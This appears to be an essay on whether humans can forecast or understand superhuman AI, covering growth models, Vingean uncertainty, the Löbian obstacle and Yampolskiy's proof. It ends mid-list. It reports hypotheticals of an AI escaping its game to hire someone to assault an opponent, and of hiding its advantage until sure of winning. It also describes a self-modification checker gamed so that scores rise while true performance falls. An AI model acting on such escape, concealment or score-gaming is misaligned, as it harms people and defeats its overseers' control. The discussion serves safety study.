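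This is a strong objection to precise forecasts and to talk of infinite output, but it does not rule out a very long boom. Suppose α is 0.9 and capital initially grows by 30 percent a year. If the saving rate stays the same, growth falls only to about 15 percent by the time capital has increased a thousandfold. With α at 0.5, growth would fall to 3 percent after only a hundredfold increase. The knife edge therefore matters less than how quickly returns diminish.

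More recent models disagree mainly about how long the slow parts of the economy hold back growth. In the 2025 paper *We Won't Be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work. In his model, machines take over every task that would otherwise hold back growth as computing power expands, and output then grows along with computing power. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, as Hanson also concluded about ems.

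*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, keeps the bottlenecks. In its model, tasks are "weak links", so the tasks left to slowly improving humans limit total output even when machines do most tasks very well. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19 percent higher by 2060. Both papers could be right, since Restrepo's conclusions are about where the economy ends up, while Jones and Tonetti follow it over the coming decades. But if machines learn the remaining tasks much faster than Jones and Tonetti assume, the gains will come sooner than they project.

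Some bottlenecks are institutional rather than technical. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in AI's abilities. They reject the view that superintelligence will transform society on its own by removing such bottlenecks, which they call technological determinism. In November 2026 they announced a research organization to study how AI spreads and what slows its spread. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

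In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, as Neely (2026) explains in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*. Part of the delay comes from rules and paperwork, which a government could change. Another part comes from the time a drug's effects take to appear in the human body. Finding out whether a drug is safe after five years of use may require somebody to take it for five years, unless a machine can learn to predict the result reliably enough to replace the trial.

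Competition pushes countries to remove institutional bottlenecks. If two countries start with equal economies and one grows by 3 percent a year while the other drops the rules that slow it down and grows by 30 percent, the second economy will be about ten times the size of the first after a decade. Hanson expected something similar inside companies, where fast machine minds would take over important decisions from slow human committees. But countries do not always copy the fastest grower. They may keep a rule because voters value it or because they have agreed with rivals to keep it, and they may become more careful if a fast grower causes a disaster.

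If human institutions do set the pace, forecasters can predict the first years after superhuman minds appear by studying how long governments take to approve a drug or build a power line. Vinge did not allow for this. Once machines make the institutions' decisions, however, past human delays are a poor guide, and forecasters must rely on physical delays and on what scarcity and competition imply.

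## How the idea entered alignment thinking

If a single mind has no rivals, forecasters can only use Bostrom's method, which starts from what the mind wants. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, also start from what a mind wants. Much of their vocabulary for prediction comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit. Yudkowsky at first accepted unknowability more firmly than Vinge did, but by 2008 he was arguing that people can foresee the result of a smarter mind's actions even when they can't foresee the actions.

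### Unknowability accepted, 1996 to 1998

In the mailing-list message *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page that tried to convey the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans and explained why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity. The page also offered an interim meaning of life: to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. These two ideas conflict because Bostrom's point that strict ignorance leaves no reason to steer the Singularity applies equally to hurrying toward it.

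In September 1998, in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky still listed unknowability among the features that his idea of the Singularity shared with Vinge's. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he gave two reasons for this unknowability, which he called the complexity barrier and the simplicity barrier.

The complexity barrier is that some processes are too large for a human brain to represent. Damien Sullivan had argued that people could in principle understand any computation by working through it with a pencil and enough paper. Yudkowsky answered with a computation that no machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) internal states can carry out. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, so even if each one could represent a state, the brain would have 10,000 times too few. Someone could follow the steps on paper and never grasp what the whole process was doing.

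People might be able to predict something about a superhuman mind even if they completely failed to understand it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet a schoolchild can calculate how its pressure changes when a piston slowly halves the volume. Yudkowsky allowed for this possibility, writing that he might even bet that the behavior humans could observe would follow a few simple rules.

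The simplicity barrier concerns the assumptions behind a forecast. People usually imagine the future by taking the present world and altering part of it. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would have no reason to alter things when it could rebuild them from nothing, much as a programmer with a major new insight throws out old code. He named three foundations of human life that would "definitely" disappear:

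- **Evolution.** Superintelligent design would replace natural selection.
- **Macroscopic physics.** He meant the large objects around us, not laws such as the light-speed limit. A basketball in flight, he wrote, uses septillions of potential computing elements to work out one simple integral, and a superintelligence would put them to better use.
- **Game theory.** The new minds might not compete at all. If they did, their methods would be either too simple to need thought or too complex to resemble human society.

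Yudkowsky argued that human emotions and institutions all rest on these three and so would vanish with them. But this case for unknowability consists largely of forecasts about the superhuman world, which is the difficulty Vinge had met. The third forecast would also undermine Hanson's economics. However, Yudkowsky gave it less support than "definitely" suggests, since he admitted that competition might continue.

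Yudkowsky also wrote in the essay that anyone who argues about life after the Singularity must be able to explain the argument to an AI that starts with no human assumptions. The claim that no mind can send a signal faster than light passes this test, but "They will spare us because we are their parents" fails because a machine need not care about parents.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to goals. He thought programmers could not give a superintelligence lasting goals, because "questions of morality are questions of truth" and a mind better at finding truth would replace any arbitrary goal with a rational one. He gave an 85 percent chance that, at least for AIs humans could design, the rational goals were certain to prevail above some level of intelligence. He trusted superintelligence to find what was good, but he did not think this made people safe, because the ultimate good might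 involve breaking up humanity for spare atoms.

He did not know what the rational goals would be, but he reduced the question to three smaller ones. Would the new minds need our atoms? Would they consider humans valuable? If so, would they force improvements on us? If they needed our atoms and did not value humans, he concluded, "we're dead". If they valued humans and forced nothing on them, people could go on living in a world of their own until they chose to grow up.

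Yudkowsky was already reasoning from goals to outcomes in a 1998 essay that concluded the Singularity is beyond our comprehension. But he had no reason to think that people could know the goals beforehand or choose them.

### Goals as a design decision

By 2001, Yudkowsky had come to see the differences between human and machine psychology as partly up to the machines' designers. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the design features that he thought would produce a benevolent AI.

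The earlier view required that learning more would change what a mind wants. Chess programs show that skill can grow a great deal while the aim stays the same. They have improved enormously since the 1990s, and their aim is still to win. But they cannot reflect on that aim, so the example doesn't settle what a mind that could reflect would do.

In October 2008 Yudkowsky published two short essays on what a person can know about a more capable mind. In one of them, *Belief in Intelligence*, a local friend drives a visitor through an unfamiliar city to the airport. The visitor has no idea which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if they had started from another part of the city.

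People usually predict the future by starting from the present and working forward, as an astronomer does with the planets. A visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport can predict that he will get there without predicting the route, or even knowing where the drive starts. But he does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. Yudkowsky described his life's work as finding out how, "not knowing the actions, we can justifiably know the consequence".

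One commenter on the essay saw nothing strange in this. A thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room at about 20°C, though nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat turns the heating on and off to maintain it. The comparison supports Yudkowsky's claim and makes it less mysterious, but it also shows when such a forecast can go wrong. A thermostat can't hold the temperature if the heater is too weak for the weather. People trust thermostats because they have seen many of them work, and the commenter likewise used the past results of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, to predict that he would win. The first superhuman mind will have no such record in the wider world.

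The change of view made a field of alignment work possible. If the result depends mainly on the goal, researchers can study goals before any superhuman machine exists. They can ask which goals would lead to a terrible world if a very capable mind pursued them, and how to give a machine a better goal.

By the same reasoning, a mistake in a goal is more serious when the machine pursuing it is more capable. Suppose a hospital tells a machine to reduce the number of patients who die on its wards. A weak machine might suggest better hygiene, while a stronger one might notice that the surest method is to send dying patients home. The hospital could correctly predict that deaths on the wards would fall to almost zero and still be horrified by how it happened.

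### Unsure of the move, sure of the winner

Chess makes it possible to put numbers on the two kinds of uncertainty. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. For outcomes with probabilities p, the total is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose that a player's opponent has 30 legal moves and she considers them equally likely. Her uncertainty about the next move is

log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits

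Chess ratings measure strength, and a gap of d points gives the stronger side an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). If the opponent is rated 800 points higher, this comes to 1/1.01, or about 99 percent. Ignoring draws, her uncertainty about the winner is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

She is therefore about 60 times as uncertain about the next move as about the winner. If all of the opponent's 40 moves were equally hard to guess, there would be about 10⁵⁹ possible sequences of moves, but she would still be nearly certain of the result.

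Real players can do a little better than this. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) notes that even a weak player can guess that Kasparov is more likely to open by moving the pawn in front of his king than the one in front of his king's knight. A weak player can also guess that Kasparov won't allow checkmate on the next move. But these guesses remove only part of the uncertainty.

An unpredictable move is not by itself a sign of intelligence. The table compares three opponents whose next moves are equally hard for the player to guess.

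| Opponent | Uncertainty about the next move | Uncertainty about the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 800 points above her | 4.9 bits | 0.08 bits, and she expects to lose |
| Exactly as strong as she is | 4.9 bits | 1 bit |
| Picks legal moves at random | 4.9 bits | Close to zero, and she expects to win |

Yudkowsky sharpened the contrast by imagining an opponent called RYK, for "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov". For every position, he writes down the probability he would give to each move Kasparov might make, and a computer picks a move at random with those probabilities. His forecast of RYK's move is the same as his forecast of Kasparov's on every turn, but he would easily beat RYK and lose badly to Kasparov.

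Yudkowsky's probabilities mean different things for RYK and for Kasparov. Suppose that on each turn he puts a total of 5 percent on moves that look terrible to him. RYK plays one of them on 5 percent of turns, so its chance of getting through 40 moves without one is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. When Kasparov plays such a move, it is nearly always because the move is good and Yudkowsky failed to see why. Kasparov picks the move he rates highest, so his choice is evidence that the move is better than all the ones Yudkowsky preferred. A queen sacrifice by RYK makes Yudkowsky more confident that he will win, but the same sacrifice by Kasparov makes him more confident that he will lose.

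A perfect reasoner's forecast of the moves would already contain its forecast of the winner, because it would have worked out the probabilities of whole games. Humans can't do that calculation, so their knowledge that Kasparov wants to win, and is good at it, adds information that their move-by-move guesses leave out.

The example also shows how little we may learn from a correct forecast of the result. Kasparov could win with a vast number of final positions, and a player who is sure he will win still doesn't know whether her bishop will survive. Everyone also knows from the rules what Kasparov is trying to do. But if he plays someone equally strong, knowing both players' goals doesn't help predict the winner, and the same would be true of rival superhuman minds.

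### Vinge's principle and uncontainable strategies

Arbital's name for the chess player's state of mind is Vingean uncertainty. It means that as an agent becomes more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident that it will get the result it seeks. Arbital's page on the term expressly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

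The first half of that definition rests on Vinge's principle, Arbital's name for the argument that anyone who could predict a smarter agent exactly would be just as smart. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later developed this reasoning into a formal proof. In chess, for example, a player who always knew where Kasparov would move in her place could make that move herself and play as well as he does. Yudkowsky pointed out that exact prediction would take more than Kasparov's skill, because she would also have to foresee his mistakes.

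The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, could not make a program that played better than they did and still know its moves in advance. But they knew how it searched and scored positions, so they knew it would try to win.

A forecaster can sometimes apply the same reasoning without knowing the goal. In Arbital's example, engineers who found hard metal pipes and superconducting cables in a giant alien machine could guess that it moved fluids and electric power efficiently, even without knowing what the power was for. This works because the same means serve many different goals, which alignment researchers call instrumental convergence. A forecaster may therefore be more confident about a mind's general methods than about its aims.

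Vingean uncertainty is uncertainty about which action an agent will choose. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* covers a related problem, that the agent may choose an action the forecaster never considered. It defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. Such an agent need not be more intelligent than they are. A fairly stupid program can surprise its makers by searching among options that humans seldom consider, so a surprise alone is weak evidence of superior intelligence.

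Strong uncontainability goes further, because the agent's plan depends on facts that people don't know, so they would not recognize it as a good plan even if they saw it. In Arbital's example, someone in the 11th century wants to cool a house. She would understand a scheme to run cold river water over the walls. If she saw a blueprint of an air conditioner with no explanation, she would have no reason to think that it cooled anything, because she would not know that a fluid absorbs heat when it evaporates and releases that heat when it is compressed and condenses.

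Strong uncontainability is a weaker condition than incomprehensibility. A patient teacher could explain to the 11th-century reader how the machine works, so it is not incomprehensible to her, but she could not have predicted it or judged it from the drawing.

Some domains are too simple for either kind of uncontainability. In noughts and crosses, a person who knows the basic strategy can play perfectly, so a superhuman player can only draw with her, and she can list everything it might do. But this holds only while the agent is confined to the board. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that uses its own circuits as a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The computer playing the game is part of the physical world, which is much more complex than the game.

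Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a domain "rich" if more thinking keeps turning up better options, and counts human psychology as one. In a rich domain, people can't make a machine safe just by listing what it must not do. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend heading to the airport takes another road if the city closes one. A machine pursuing a result will likewise look for the nearest unblocked way to get it. This gives alignment researchers another reason to concentrate on goals.

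A commenter on that page objected that the discussion often assumes an extremely powerful agent, although the hardest problems may come from systems that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. Such a system might be clever enough to do things nobody expected but too unreliable to achieve its goals. Forecasters could then predict neither its actions nor their results. They can be most confident about outcomes when a very capable mind acts in a stable situation, but both conditions may be absent in the first years of superhuman AI.

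### Approving a smarter successor

Once machines design other machines, as Good expected, each designer will face the same problem as Deep Blue's programmers. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares examined this problem in a 2015 technical report, "Vingean Reflection". According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), they started from Vinge's principle, by which a machine that builds a smarter successor can't work out the successor's actions in detail. It has to approve the design by reasoning about it abstractly, and they called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

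The standard theory of rational choice is little help here. Under this theory, an agent estimates how good the result of each possible action would be and takes the best action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning the agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Such an agent could work out its successor's moves at once and would gain nothing from the successor's greater intelligence.

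Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed research on agents that rely on formal proofs. They thought it unlikely that real machines would act only on proofs, but they considered this the best available model of abstract reasoning. Suppose that a machine controls the gates of a dam and must never let water over the top. It designs a faster successor that moves a gate only after proving that the move is safe. The first machine can then reason as follows:

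1. The successor makes a move only if it has proved the move safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So every move it makes will be safe.

This argument applies to all the successor's moves without specifying any of them. *Vingean reflection*, a page on the same subject, makes it a rule that a machine should refer to its successor's actions only in general statements about "every" or "some" action.

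The second step causes a logical problem. If both machines reason by the same rules, then by accepting that whatever the successor proves is true, the first machine accepts that whatever it proves itself is true. That sounds harmless, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that it is not. Take any claim C, even a false one, and let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then C is true." Logicians know how to construct such a sentence in any system that can handle basic arithmetic. The machine can now reason in four steps:

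1. Suppose L is provable. Then the machine can prove L, and it can also prove that L is provable. Together these prove C. So if L is provable, C is provable.
2. The machine accepts that if C is provable, then C is true.
3. So if L is provable, C is true. This is exactly what L states, so the machine has now proved L.
4. Since L is provable, C is true.

The machine could use this argument to prove that the dam is safe, that it is not safe, or that 1 equals 2. A consistent machine therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are correct. Alignment researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. It also affects a machine that never builds another machine, because its future self is a kind of successor. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* asks why an agent that cannot trust its future self's reasoning should value its own continued existence.

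One way around this problem is to build a successor that reasons by weaker rules, since a stronger system can often prove a weaker one correct. But that successor can trust only something weaker still, so the machines would lose reasoning power with each generation. Another way is to trust the successor without a reason, and *Embedded Agency* describes what goes wrong. Suppose a machine has to press a button, but it doesn't matter on which day. It leaves the job to tomorrow's version of itself, which it trusts. Each later version does the same, so the button never gets pressed.

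Researchers have since found partial solutions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and proposes two that avoid it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, suggests that a system should accept a change to itself only if the change comes with a proof, so that people can still prove things about the system as it changes.

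In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved a related limit on automatic checks. No checker that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed new version of a program can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. To prove this, they constructed a program that looks up the checker's verdict on itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. The limit also holds for checkers that use randomness and are allowed to make some errors.

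This theorem means that a checker for every possible program must either accept some bad changes or reject some good ones. Safe checking is still possible, because a checker that rejects every change never accepts a bad one. Moser and colleagues also showed that the guarantees return if each test has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite, but they then apply only to the test score. In one of their constructions, every accepted change raises the score while the program's true performance falls.

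These limits apply to proof and perfect checking, which people rarely have when they trust someone. A woman who leaves herself a note to pay the rent can reasonably expect to pay it tomorrow, because she usually does. Such evidence may be enough for one new machine, but it is less reassuring over a long series of them. If each machine has a 99 percent chance of keeping its predecessor's goal, and the chances are independent, the goal has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 generations. At 99.9 percent per generation, the chance is 90 percent. A forecast based on the first machine's goal would therefore become less reliable with each generation, even if it was very good at first.

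### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares made the most confident version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book argues that AI companies are trying to build machines smarter than humans at everything and that success would end life on Earth. In *Resources for Introduction*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write under the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" that it is hard to predict when such a machine will arrive or how it will defeat us. They consider our defeat itself about as easy to predict as a person's loss to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.

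The comparison with chess supports only part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, because everyone knows Stockfish's goal. They think today's methods cannot reliably give a machine the goals its makers intend, so they don't claim to know what goals the first superhuman machine will have. They therefore can't predict the result from a known goal, as the visitor predicts arrival at the airport. They must also claim that nearly every goal a machine might have leads to the same result for humans, because nearly every goal calls for matter and energy that people need to stay alive. That claim relies on instrumental convergence, and a chess game can't test it. They now think they know the answers to the first two questions in Yudkowsky's 1998 essay: the machines will have a use for our atoms and will not value us.

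Many reviewers were not persuaded. Understanding AI titled its review *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, and Kraus (2025) chose the title *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog rejected the book's near-certainty and agreed with an estimate that puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 percent. In a long reply, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, praised the blogger's reasoning but disputed much of it.

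The rules of chess define exactly what it means to lose to Stockfish, but in the wider world a less capable party can lose to a more capable one in many ways. The stronger side might kill the weaker, take its land, trade with it on poor terms or ignore it. Even if we know that a superhuman machine would win any contest, we can't infer from that alone which of these to expect. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we should expect the worst of them, but their forecast can be no more certain than that argument, however sure we are that the machine would win.

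Critics have also questioned whether anyone can be sure how a process will end while knowing nothing about the middle. An astronomer certain that an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually say where telescopes will find it next month. Even in chess, a spectator can expect the much stronger player to be ahead by move 30. Someone confident that superhuman AI will kill everyone should therefore be able to name some signs that would come first. A defender of the book could answer that a machine that expected resistance would hide its advantage until it was sure of winning. This is reasonable, but it leaves people with fewer ways to check the forecast while they can still act on it.

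## Can a lesser mind predict or understand a greater one?

According to Vinge's principle, anyone who could predict a smarter agent exactly would be just as smart. Eugene Leitl made a similar argument about understanding in July 1998, in a passage that Damien Sullivan quoted in *Re: The Singularity*. Leitl doubted that he could understand a superintelligence (SI) to any meaningful extent, because if he could, "it wouldn't be an SI, or I would be its peer." The two arguments need separate answers because prediction and understanding don't always go together. A dog on its way to the vet can predict the needle without understanding it, and someone who understands how a lottery drum works still can't predict the draw.

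### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the argument about prediction into a proof. He claimed that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
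2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The argument has to suppose that a person can predict every decision the machine makes, because predicting a few would not make her as smart as the machine. The proof therefore shows only that she will get at least one decision wrong. Someone who correctly predicted 999,999 of a machine's next million decisions would not contradict the theorem. The one she missed might matter more than all the others, but the proof doesn't establish that, or how often she will be wrong.

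Yampolskiy acknowledged that his result allows for statistical forecasts that do better than chance. He called the result a general limit on how well such forecasts can perform, and thought the limit would be especially noticeable in unfamiliar domains. That may well be true, but familiarity isn't a factor in his proof.

He also proposed a way to measure unpredictability, called Bayesian surprise, which is the amount by which an observation changes someone's beliefs. Suppose that Ada thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. It lands heads, so she now gives a probability of 1/3 to "fair" and 2/3 to "two heads". Her surprise is

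1/3 × log₂(1/3 ÷ 1/2) + 2/3 × log₂(2/3 ÷ 1/2) ≈ 0.08 bits

If she had been certain from the start that the coin was fair, she would have learned nothing about it from the toss, and her Bayesian surprise would have been zero even though she couldn't predict how it would land. Bayesian surprise therefore measures how much an observer learns, not how hard an action is to guess. Someone who already knows that Kasparov is a genius may fail to guess most of his moves and yet learn very little about him from any of them.

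### More time, or a copy

The third step of the proof assumes that anyone who makes all the same decisions as another person must be as smart as that person. Suppose a grandmaster plays a game at one second a move, and an amateur with three days and a shelf of books for each move works out every move he made. She has matched all his decisions, but she would lose badly to him if they both had one second a move.

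The proof doesn't cover Vinge's weak superhumanity, a mind that is merely faster than ours. If being smart includes being quick, the amateur is a counterexample to the third step. If it doesn't, the step holds, but a merely faster mind doesn't count as smarter, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Such a mind may still be unpredictable in practice, because a forecast that takes three days is of little use when the decision takes a second.

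A predictor could also run a copy of the machine, because a program that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs and random numbers produces the same output. A child who has never learned how a knight moves could predict Stockfish's moves by running it on a second, faster computer and writing down each move before the first computer plays it. This is a counterexample to the claim in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that predicting Stockfish's moves would require us to be at least as good at chess as Stockfish.

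Yampolskiy could answer that the child and the copy together are as good at chess as Stockfish, so no *person* has predicted it. This saves the proof, but only as a limit on what people can work out in their heads, which is rarely how engineers predict anything important.

Copies have practical problems that the proof doesn't mention. To predict what a machine that runs a company will do, a copy needs to receive the same phone calls as the original, including those that nobody has made yet. Testers can invent calls and see how the copy responds, but they learn only about the calls they thought of. The copy is also a superhuman mind, so they would have to confine it while they watched it, and Vinge doubted that people could do that.

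Announcing a forecast can also make it false. A toddler who hears that he will choose the red cup can take the blue one. An agent that learns of a prediction and wants to defy it can do so whether or not it is smarter than the predictor, so this kind of unpredictability does not require superintelligence.

The same is true of a theorem that Yampolskiy listed as strongly related to his own. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether its behavior has a particular property, such as eventually printing the number 7. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, a commentary from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, traces a more recent argument that people cannot contain a superintelligence to Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out a method that works on all programs, but people can often settle the question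 for a particular one, such as a program whose only instruction is to print a 7. The theorem also limits superhuman minds that work by computation, and it covers programs with no intelligence at all, so it gives the greater mind no advantage over the lesser.

Yampolskiy's proof has not become stronger since 2019. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats it word for word.

### What the proof leaves open

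Yampolskiy himself wrote that people can usually predict the overall behavior of an intelligent system without knowing the steps in between. He cited work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that repeatedly change according to the states of their neighbors. For some of these systems, the only known way to find out a particular cell's state after a million rounds is to run all million. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and kept only a summary of each block. They found that in some cases the summaries followed a simpler rule that a forecaster could use to calculate the large-scale pattern without following the individual cells.

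This result shows that a process can be predictable on a large scale even when its details are unpredictable. It doesn't show that a world run by superhuman minds would have simple large-scale rules. Economists think they know a few such rules, including how competition affects prices, but each depends on assumptions about that world.

Yampolskiy concluded from his proof that completely safe AI will forever be impossible, though people can still make AI safer. That conclusion needs another premise, that the decisions we fail to predict include harmful ones. This doesn't follow from our failure to predict them, because someone can know that every action a machine takes will have a certain property without knowing any of the actions, as the designer of the dam's successor machine hoped to. The premise is plausible for a machine that acts freely in the world, where people cannot list all its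 options, but it isn't part of the proof.

### The universality argument

Sullivan's reply to Leitl was "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation, given the right instructions and enough memory.
2. A patient person with a pencil and enough paper can do everything that Turing's machine does.
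3. An AI is a computer program, so its thinking is a computation.
4. A person can therefore carry out any thinking that an AI can.

Sullivan thought that people who expected an incomprehensible AI were "slightly incoherent". They relied on Turing's work to argue that a machine could think, then assumed that it would eventually do things Turing's machine could not. The one exception he allowed was that people might run out of memory.

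In his comment in the 1998 exchange, Sullivan compared the gap between people and superhumans to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. The second has about 4,000 times as much memory, but both are computers. He wrote that a real difference in kind would be like the difference between any computer and a wristwatch. He thought only faith could lead someone to believe in another such difference above us, but he admitted he might never know if he was wrong.

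The novelist Greg Egan took a similar view in a 2009 interview. He suspected that humans crossed a threshold when they mastered abstract reasoning, putting them on an equal footing with any other being that had mastered it. His example was his home computer from 1988, which could in principle do anything his 2008 computer could if he was willing to spend all day swapping floppy disks. He made an exception for responding to outside events in real time. That exception matters much more for predicting a superhuman mind than for understanding one, because a prediction has to be finished before the event.

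Hanson found this kind of argument persuasive but was aware of its appeal. He wrote in *Incomprehensible Minds* that he had been "seduced by the apparent generality of human language and computation abilities".

The main weakness of Sullivan's argument is that someone can carry out a computation without understanding it. A clerk could receive a million numbers and a book of rules for changing them, follow the rules for years, and end up with numbers that correctly forecast the weather in Dublin. If nobody told her that the numbers stood for air pressure and temperature, she wouldn't know that it would rain there, or even that she had been working on the weather.

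A person who worked through a superhuman mind's program by hand would be in the same position. She would write down its decisions correctly but might have no idea of the reasons for them. The universality argument therefore supports prediction more directly than understanding, although Sullivan offered it as an argument about understanding. Working by hand would also be very slow. If the machine performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the person performs one, she will need about 32 million years to work through one second of its thinking.

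The physicist David Deutsch's version avoids this weakness because it concerns explanations instead of steps. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any being could understand. They invent new ideas and criticize them, and he saw no limit to what this process could explain. People might lack the speed or memory to understand some things, but they could build machines to help with both. He also thought that believing part of the world is forever beyond explanation was no better than believing in the supernatural.

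Deutsch's claim, if true, would rule out incomprehensible minds, but it has much less support than Turing's. Turing defined exactly which operations his machine performed, then proved that one machine could imitate all the others. Nobody has defined explanation that exactly, so nobody can give the corresponding proof. The long success of science is evidence for Deutsch's view, but we would probably see the same success if people could explain only part of the world and had not yet reached the parts they can't explain.

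### Closed concepts

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that there are limits to what a given kind of mind can understand. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to any property or theory that its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp. He thought closure varied between species, so something closed to a rat might be open to a monkey, and something closed to a monkey might be open to us. A property closed to us can still be natural and even simple.

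McGinn's own example was consciousness. He believed that some property of the brain explains why people have experiences, but that human minds cannot grasp it. Introspection gives us access only to our experiences, and observation only to the brain, so he thought neither method could lead us to a concept of what connects the two.

Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with monkeys is misleading, because a monkey cannot understand the question either, such as what an electron is. Humans can ask how the brain produces experience, and they could ask what a superhuman mind was planning. This difference is real, but being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer.

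Cognitive closure and Turing's universality can both be true, because Turing's result covers the manipulation of symbols, while McGinn's claim is about forming concepts. The clerk with the rule book could carry out every step of a theory even if she could not form its central concept.

It is hard to see how anyone could confirm a case of closure. If people fail to understand something for fifty years, it may be closed to them, or they may just need another ten years or a better teacher. McGinn gives a reason to suspect closure in one case by explaining why introspection and observation both fall short. Nobody could give a similar explanation for the thoughts of superhuman minds that do not exist yet.

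### A proof of a billion steps

Even if no concept is closed to humans, they still have short lives. Suppose that a superhuman mind writes a proof of 10⁹ steps, each so simple that a person can check it in a second. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so one reader needs

10⁹ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 32 years

without sleep. If she works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, she needs 139 years. A thousand such readers could check it in seven weeks, but none of them would know how it worked as a whole.

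People understand long arguments by condensing them. If every 1,000 steps of a billion-step proof establish one small result, the proof contains a million small results. If every 1,000 of those establish one larger result, it contains 1,000 larger ones. Someone who spent ten minutes on each larger result could finish in about four weeks of full-time work. She would then know how the argument went and could look more closely at any part she doubted.

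Not every proof can be condensed in this way. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules. Suppose that, in a system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, every provable statement of n symbols had a proof no longer than some limit that a computer could calculate from n. A computer could then find out whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Turing and Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no computer can do this for all statements. So whatever computable limit you choose, some provable statements have only longer proofs. In particular, some provable statements that fit on one line have no proof within that system short enough for any human to read.

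The longest of these proofs would be too long even for a superhuman mind, since some have more steps than there are atoms in the universe. But a machine that checks a trillion steps a second could check a proof of 10¹⁸ steps in under 12 days, which no group of humans could do. If some proofs of about that length can't be shortened much, a superhuman mind could know why their conclusions were true when people could not. Adding new axioms would shorten some of these proofs, but the same reasoning applies to the enlarged system. Nobody knows whether any facts that people care about are of this kind.

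### Trust before understanding

The AI-made mathematics of late 2026 gave people their first good opportunity to test these ideas. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, which allows people to trust a result before they understand why it is true. Three things have to be right:

- **The statement.** Someone has to read it, usually a page or so with its definitions, and confirm that it means what it should.
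- **The steps.** A small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the earlier ones, so no human needs to read them.
- **The kernel.** If it has a flaw, it might accept a false proof.

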